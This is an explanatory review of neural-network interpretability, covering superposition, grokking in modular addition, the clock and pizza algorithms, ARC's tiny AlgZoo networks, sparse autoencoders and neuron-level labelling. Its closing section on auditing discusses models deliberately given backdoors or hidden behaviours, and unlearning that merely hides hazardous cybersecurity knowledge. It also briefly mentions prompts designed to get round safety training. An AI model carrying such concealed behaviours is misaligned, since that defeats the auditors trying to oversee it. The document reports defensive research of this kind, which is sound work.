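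Larger networks have far more variants. Shuffling the neurons in a layer of 512 gives more than 10^1166 equivalent versions. Even more changes are possible where a network has no ReLU, such as in the lists of numbers that stand for words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that someone could apply a random linear transformation to all those lists, undo it in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but is made of completely different numbers.

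Those variants all share one method. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for deeper differences among thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Recurrent networks feed their activations back into themselves. Networks that performed equally well could have very different internal solutions. An explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another, even if both were built and trained the same way.

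### Three features in two dimensions

Some neurons in image networks stand for one thing, as researchers hoped they all would, but others do not. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines such polysemantic neurons as ones that fire in response to many unrelated features.

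Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, proposed that polysemantic neurons appear because networks store more features than they have room for, which they call superposition. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has to record three features, A, B and C, with only two numbers. It can assign each feature an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

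A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the arrows for the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Stored numbers | Read-outs for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
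| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, compared with 43 per cent if each is active half the time.

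A researcher who examined the stored numbers one at a time would be confused, because the first number changes with all three features and the second is 0.87 for B, −0.87 for C and 0 for A. If the features were "cat", "car" and "French text", both numbers would seem to mix unrelated things. The meaningful units are the three arrows, which don't correspond one-to-one with the two numbers.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements. They gave networks lists of made-up features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it:

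output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W holds the arrows, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is the biases. When the network had only two numbers in which to store five features of unequal importance, what it stored depended on how often each feature was absent. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

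The best arrangement changes abruptly. For instance, a network with two features and one dimension can store either feature alone or both in opposite directions, and the best choice switches suddenly as the features become rarer. Gradient descent also has trouble moving from one arrangement to another. Elhage and colleagues had to train some networks several times and keep the version with the lowest loss, so the structure in any single network can depend on its starting weights.

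A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore in principle hold many times that number of rare features, with a little interference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference, because interference with those features does more damage.

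Nobody designed these networks to overlap their features. The overlap, called superposition, appears because it reduces the loss when a network has fewer dimensions than features, and it makes single neurons hard to read. But anyone who knows the direction that represents each feature can decode the whole network, so superposition doesn't make a network inscrutable.

The arrows are hard to find in a real network. Elhage and colleagues had made up the features, so they had a complete list to compare with the weights, but nobody has such a list for a language model. They wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in 2026 researchers were still disputing how well superposition describes large ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats superposition only as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

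### Sudden from outside, gradual inside

The best-known small network does clock arithmetic, in which 10 plus 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. They used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in language models, with 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights (calculated from its published dimensions). They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

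The network soon got every training pair right but nearly all the remaining pairs wrong, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the remaining pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing. It represents each number as an angle, as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, and together they make 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, or 1. The network uses the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to add two angles, then scores every possible answer c with a wave:

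cos(w(a + b − c))

The wave is highest when c is the right answer. A single wave isn't reliable, because with the slowest possible wave the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour 0.998. So the network adds five faster waves, which go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If the five have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

This explanation also predicts the effects of changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much higher, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

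Once they knew the five frequencies, they could go back to saved copies of the network and see when these had appeared. They measured how well each copy did using only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. The history has three stages:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
- From then until about pass 9,400, the clock mechanism grew steadily while the accuracy on new pairs barely changed.
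- Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the accuracy shot up.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drove the later stages. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the clock mechanism does, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers once the mechanism can replace them. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised. Training favoured a compact solution here, but only because the shorter method happened to need smaller weights.

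In Krakauer and colleagues' terms, the better evidence of emergence is the network's internal structure, not the sudden jump in accuracy. A few frequencies describe that structure well enough to predict what the network will do. The grokking experiment also shows that a network's outputs alone can mislead, since an observer who could only test the network would have noticed nothing for 8,000 passes while the mechanism formed. Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come, even with their new measurements.

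They write in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they left one layer a black box. They showed that its 512 neurons produce the right combinations of sines and cosines, but not how the neurons do it. The later paper explains this step as numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up many small pieces.

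### One method or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with 59 numbers and found what looked like a second method. Some of their networks used ordinary attention, the transformer operation that combines information from different parts of the input. In others, they fixed the attention to give every part equal weight.

The second kind of network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all pairs with that sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, like finding a slice of pizza. To treat both ends of a line alike, it needs an absolute value,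 which two ReLU neurons can compute, as in the XOR network that compares its inputs.

The method cannot distinguish between sums when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and was 91.4 per cent with three. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

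They also built networks with intermediate levels of attention. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Every network in the comparison had perfect accuracy, so nobody could have detected the switch by checking their answers.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza networks use two different methods. They downloaded one of each from Zhong and colleagues' published networks and studied together all the neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons formed a filled disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. A true clock would produce only the rim. After examining hundreds more groups, they concluded that the clock method "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract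 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that such networks share one abstract method, though they differ in detail.

Both sides agree that the networks place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies, but they disagree about the middle step. This much disagreement is surprising for a network that does simple arithmetic and that anyone can download. The clock explanation passed demanding tests in 2023 but may still have been partly wrong.

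The famous explanation covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, a less noticed result that is more worrying for anyone who hopes to decode everything. By a fairly strict measure, 34 per cent of their one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. These networks also got every answer right, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

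A network can look inscrutable because researchers are analyzing it with the wrong mathematics. Networks trained on modular multiplication, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, looked much messier than those trained on modular addition. They seemed to use every frequency instead of a few, and some researchers concluded that their method was harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. The networks turn multiplication into addition by treating each number as a power of the same base and adding the exponents. With remainders after division by 17, for example, 5 is 3^5 and 10 is 3^3, so 5 times 10 is 3^8, or 16. Once the analysis used the exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups, which showed that the weights were as readable as those of the networks that add.

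### When several explanations fit

Finding an explanation that works doesn't rule out others. The counting version of the XOR network computes h1 − 2·h2, which equals (h1 − h2) − h2. The part in brackets is 1 whenever at least one input is on, and h2 is 1 when both are. So the same weights fit two explanations, "count, then cancel" and "at least one, but not both".

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked how common this is. They trained small networks on simple logical functions like XOR so that they could list every candidate explanation. Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and look for its steps in the activations. Neither method gave a unique answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second,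 several algorithms matched the same network's activations, and a single algorithm matched different parts of the network.

The two accounts of the XOR network are the same formula with the brackets in different places. They make the same predictions about any change to the weights, so choosing between them is a matter of taste. When two explanations make different predictions, another experiment can separate them. But Méloux and colleagues showed that the field's usual tests are too weak to pick out one explanation, even when researchers can check every possibility, so an observer of such a network has too many explanations rather than none.

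Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that gradient descent often splits what should be one piece of knowledge into disconnected fragments and tangles them with unrelated ones. For example, a well-organized network that draws a symmetrical face would store the shape of an eye once and use it for both eyes. A fractured network would use separate neurons to draw each eye, and adjusting one of those neurons might also bend the chin.

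One experiment compared networks that each draw a single picture, so every neuron's activity could be displayed as a picture too. Some of the networks came from an open-ended evolutionary process, and others learned to draw the same images by gradient descent. Their outputs were almost identical, but the evolved networks were much better organized internally.

If this held generally, much of the mess would come from the training method rather than the task, and would be avoidable in principle. But the comparison covers only a few pictures, and the tidy networks came from a process that did not start with those pictures as targets. Nobody yet knows how to evolve a language model this way. The addition networks also show that gradient descent can produce neat structure, at least on a task as regular as adding numbers on a circle.

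### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to people who hope to understand large ones completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and are trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

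| Weights | Neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 lists | Fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

ARC's standard is stricter than most. An explanation has to let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on sample lists. ARC also measures, in bits, how much surprising information the explanation depends on. For instance, the fact that a weight is positive counts as one bit, because a random weight would be positive half the time. An explanation counts as full understanding only if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network.

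The smallest of the three networks meets this standard. In a list of two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, and the network finds it by comparing them. ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. After reading both numbers, one of its neurons holds ReLU(x1 − x0) and the other holds ReLU(x0 − x1), the same comparison as in the second XOR network. The trained version weights the two numbers slightly unequally in some cases, by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this mismatch to calculate an error rate of 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation took about 40 bits.

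The network with 432 weights is far harder to explain. Its 16 neurons allow up to 2^160 on-off combinations over the ten steps, too many to check one by one, so ARC looked for meaningful parts instead. It found that two neurons together track the largest number so far. If the list begins 3, 7, the first holds about 3 and the second about 4, the amount by which the 7 raised the maximum. Three more neurons build on these. Two of them compare the latest number with the largest number in the list when one earlier entry is left out, which helps find the second largest.

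That accounts for 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 are densely connected to one another, and ARC couldn't match most of them to any step in a procedure. Its researchers designed a 22-neuron network that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy, so they know a good method, but they don't know how the trained network does it with only 16. Others who took up the challenge have found patterns in more of the neurons, but ARC researcher Jacob Hilton still described the collection as uninterpreted in his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

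Søgaard hypothesized that no small model is inference-opaque, meaning that experts can always say why a small model generally gives the outputs it does. The 432-weight network is the best candidate so far for a counterexample, but it isn't decisive, because ARC's standard for an explanation is higher than Søgaard's and only a few people have tried to explain the network. ARC hasn't put much effort into networks with between 32 and 432 weights, so nobody knows at what size the difficulty begins.

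Size doesn't explain this failure well. A person could read out all 432 weights in under ten minutes. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues has about 500 times as many, and researchers understand it much better, although ARC doesn't think anyone has explained that kind of network to ARC's standard either. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In addition on a circle, every number plays the same role, so a mechanism that works for one pair works for all of them, and mathematicians already had the right tool for describing it. Finding the second largest of ten numbers has less symmetry, and the smaller network gets it wrong about once in every 21 lists, so a complete explanation has to cover its mistakes as well.

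ARC argues that fully understanding its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, since language models can easily do the same tasks. That is reasonable if "fully" is used in ARC's sense. But a large model might find the second-largest number by a more orderly method than a network with only 16 neurons. People also often want a less complete understanding of a large model, such as knowing which features led to a particular answer.

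## What inspection of large trained networks has recovered

Nobody requires an explanation of a language model to let someone calculate the model's accuracy from its weights, which is the standard ARC set for its tiny networks. Researchers who study large models usually start with a short phrase for what each neuron responds to, and in 2023 even that looked hopeless.

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, then checked whether GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its description. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. The same year, Anthropic rated neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form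 any hypothesis about it.

Many researchers concluded that individual neurons were the wrong unit to analyze. If a network stores its features in superposition, as overlapping directions in its activation space, each neuron responds to a mixture of features, and only the directions correspond to single features. Researchers therefore needed a way to find these directions without knowing the features in advance.

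### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that learns to copy the first network's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

copy = D·f + c

where E and D are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and f has many more entries than x. Each entry of f should stand for one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training lowers this total:

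(squared difference between x and its copy) + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first part favours accurate copies. The second, weighted by λ, penalises every active entry, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few features.

The three arrows A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87) store three features in two numbers. When only B is active, the stored numbers are −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder that has learned all three arrows then produces f = (0, 1, 0) and copies the stored numbers perfectly. The middle entry of f represents B, while neither stored number represents a feature by itself.

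If A and B are both active, f is 0.5, 0.5, 0, and the copy is only half as large as it should be. An autoencoder with room for a fourth entry could fix this by giving the pair its own arrow. This would also lower the penalty, because one active entry adds less to it than two. But the list of features would then include "A and B", which is not a separate feature of the network.

Large sparse autoencoders have recovered many features from language models. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, and when researchers forced that feature to a high value, the model responded that it was the bridge. But the autoencoders' reconstructions of a model's activations also lose a lot of information. The same year, OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, and GPT-4 then performed about as well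 as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's size and on the sparsity penalty λ, and there is no true list of features to compare them with.

A more basic worry is that the method can find features where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods, including some that intervene on the network, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

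### The return to neurons

Language models now use a slightly different neuron from the ReLU kind. It computes two weighted sums of its inputs, puts the first through a smoothed version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second to get its activation. When the first sum is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero whatever the second sum is, so the first sum acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation can be positive or negative. If the first sum is 2, a second sum of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and a second sum of −3 gives about −5.3.

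The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers read. Positive and negative activations push this total in opposite directions, so one neuron can have two separate functions. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

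He explains most of the apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron develops new functions related to its original one, then others related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

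Superposition and Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization make different predictions about a neuron that responds to a mix of features. Under superposition, the network combines features because they seldom occur together, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the combination. Under recursive generalization, each feature is connected to another in the mix, and researchers can check this by watching the neuron develop during training.

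Cammarata also thinks he and others misread the classic examples. One was the image neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now says it detects a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Another was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could reassemble it. He writes that no later neuron reassembles it and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

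His percentages are rough, as he acknowledges, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds faintly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Automatic tools make mistakes too. One listed several "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron because it examined only the words before each activation, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

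The figures of 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent are therefore not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed. In 2023 a description had to predict a neuron's activations closely, while in 2026 Cammarata counted a pole if it had one main function. A reader with enough imagination can also connect almost any two things seen together. The histories of neurons in training are better evidence because they show the connecting steps in order.

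### Testing the descriptions

Some stricter tests had already suggested the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced how language models reach particular outputs, once through neurons and once through sparse autoencoder features. Circuits made of neurons needed no more parts than circuits made of features, so the autoencoders had not shortened the explanations.

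Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the neurons are in separate groups called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few experts. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent.

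The network's output depends more on strong activations than on faint ones, and the strong ones are also the easiest to describe. If the output had depended on the faint ones, a label for a neuron's strongest responses would have covered only the least important part of what the neuron does.

They next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped each neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role related to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic".

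AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary English. A separate model received only the description and had to do three things with it:

- predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternative was random text;
- guess the neuron's activation token by token, so that the guesses could stand in for the real neuron;
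- write new text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy contrast. A description like "Colorado" would probably pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's sports teams. The second result comes from a harder test. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced the neuron's output with the guesses. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. An untrained network could not pass this test by luck in the way Méloux and colleagues worry about, because its predictions are already worthless and switching off a neuron would not make them worse.

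The remaining 27 per cent is evidence that, even when a neuron fires strongly, a short English description leaves out some of what the rest of the network uses.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it adds "John", although its inputs alone suggest two unrelated jobs. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

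They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This measurement differs from Cammarata's 7 per cent. The John neuron serves two unrelated topics but still counts as adding a single concept.

They read the outputs with the J-lens, which measures how small changes to the numbers at one layer affect the model's later processing, and averages the effects over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and describe an improved version that mostly discards the worst groups of positions. The 1 per cent figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens, which could miss a second concept if the neuron adds it only weakly.

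Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output keeps its meaning in other layers, by moving outputs from one layer to another. The meaning stayed the same across most layers. If it had changed at every layer, researchers would have needed a new dictionary for each one.

Facts were harder to locate. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron holds the fact. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to it. So a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable, which the superposition account gave people reason to doubt.

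### How many neurons an answer takes

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the independent researchers behind inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The researchers allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured the share of neurons it had to keep for every token. In all four families of dense models, which don't have separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent.

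But the larger models also have far more neurons to begin with, so the number they needed went up.

| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

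The largest Gemma model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading out their labels at one per second would take more than three days. This is the size barrier that Søgaard identified.

The objection is weaker for explanations of a single choice. The 286,000 neurons keep the model's predictions almost unchanged in every respect, including spelling, grammar and which unlikely words to rule out. Fewer neurons may be enough to determine whether the next word is "John" or "Mark", and the circuits of Arora and colleagues explain choices of this narrower kind.

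inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 per cent figure depends on what is counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons compete in a single ranking. Both are still small shares.

The router may also make an expert's neurons look more selective than they are, because they receive only tokens that it has already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which word it receives. They had also announced a study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent directly.

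The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, argues that a theory of a network should predict what happens in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected behaviour was the original reason for this research. The post proposes harder material, such as gibberish, made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells a researcher more about what the model will do than the prompt does. Pointing to a neuron labelled "Colorado" that fires on a question about Colorado wouldn't meet that standard.

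### Where superposition may remain

The neuron results do not refute superposition, because they concern only one place where it could occur. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. A model could have perfectly readable neurons and still pack more features into the residual stream than the stream has dimensions.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, believes that this is usual in well-trained models near full capacity. The neurons discussed here are the ones in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. As further evidence, she cites a method that splits a model's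 weights into working parts and found fewer parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

If she is right, the difficulty may remain even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain why in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. To follow a computation, researchers need to know how strongly one part of the network affects another. They can calculate this from the list of numbers that the first part writes into the residual stream and the list that the second part uses to read it. But when many parts share a small space, these lists overlap even if the parts are unrelated.

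In the three-arrow example, suppose one neuron writes along B and another reads along A. Multiplying the two arrows together gives −0.5, so it looks as though the first neuron suppresses the second. But if A and B never occur in the same text, the connection has no effect. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic had seen many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. To study the problem, Turner and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the outputs and whether it helps. They hope that identifying interference accurately might let researchers delete it and leave a network they can read.

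Directions may also be less dependable than this picture assumes. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a list of numbers that changes a language model's behaviour when added to its activations. The same list steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. If a direction stood for a concept, adding more of it should have produced more of the same concept. He also made two lists that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

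These lists show that a label that is correct at ordinary strengths could fail at unusual ones, so researchers who force neurons to extreme values should watch for such failures. Hewitt built the lists on purpose, so they don't show that a model's own neurons behave this way.

### Labels and explanations

Cammarata's essay divided researchers, according to Newsroom America's summary. One called it a major moment in scientific history, and another thought it was the most important AI paper of the year. But Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of clock arithmetic, found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading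 models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

One researcher can report 90 per cent and another less than 0.01 per cent because they are counting different things. The XOR network shows how much such measures can differ. Its first hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on, and its second fires when both are on. Someone who knows only this can describe every hidden neuron correctly, and so scores 100 per cent. But to tell whether the network detects that exactly one input is on or that at least one is, she also needs to know the connections to the output, which subtract the second neuron's value twice in the first case and once in the second.

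A large model has far more connections than neurons, and the connections matter in combinations that change from one text to the next. Hilton's colleagues could say what 5 of the 16 neurons in ARC's 432-weight network do, but they couldn't explain how the network finds the second-largest number. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent if it is read as a judgement that labels are a small part of an explanation. It can't be a measurement, because nobody has a way to measure the whole.

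The work on labels is still useful. Before 2026, many researchers thought they would have to replace a network with an approximation before they could study it, and any conclusion about the approximation might be false of the network itself. If neurons are usable parts, researchers can skip the approximation and experiment on the original network.

### Machines as investigators

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than a hundred working years, so progress on this scale depends on AI agents. An agent can propose a description, find or write text that should make the neuron fire, check the result, and revise the description if it is wrong. GPT-4 did much less in 2023, when it wrote descriptions from examples of a neuron's activity.

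The agents' descriptions are in plain English, which makes them more useful to people than a table of numbers, but so far mostly other machines have used them. In the tests by Tigges and colleagues, a model used the descriptions to predict and imitate each neuron. Nobody will read a million descriptions, and a person who asks an agent to summarise them has to trust a system whose workings are no better understood.

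That isn't a reason to reject the descriptions, since anyone can test one against its neuron. But if only a machine can hold the full account of a network, the network is still essentially opaque to people in Humphreys's sense.

### Auditing a whole model

To find out whether a model has a dangerous tendency it hasn't yet shown, a safety auditor has to know what the labelled parts don't account for, even though she may not care about most of the model's neurons.

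Inspection can already find things that behaviour conceals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found evidence that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge through mechanisms that resemble backdoors, although a tester could mistake the models' lower accuracy on questions for forgetting.

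Shone and Dunlap also studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors or other hidden behaviours, and neurons helped an auditor find these. Unlike in most real audits, they could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the model before this extra training, so they knew where to look. Neurons that they or a Claude agent had selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

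Failure to find misalignment is much harder to interpret. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". An auditor who understands 97 per cent of a model's neurons can't assume that the other 3 per cent are harmless. The backdoors of Christiano and colleagues were rare exceptions, and an exception that matters could be in a neuron's second role or in its weak activations, which the sparsity tests set to zero because they seldom affect the loss.

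Two of the largest teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI safe, using experiments to check its progress. The team thought that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). These behaviours involve large models that act as agents in complicated settings and reason at length.

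Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

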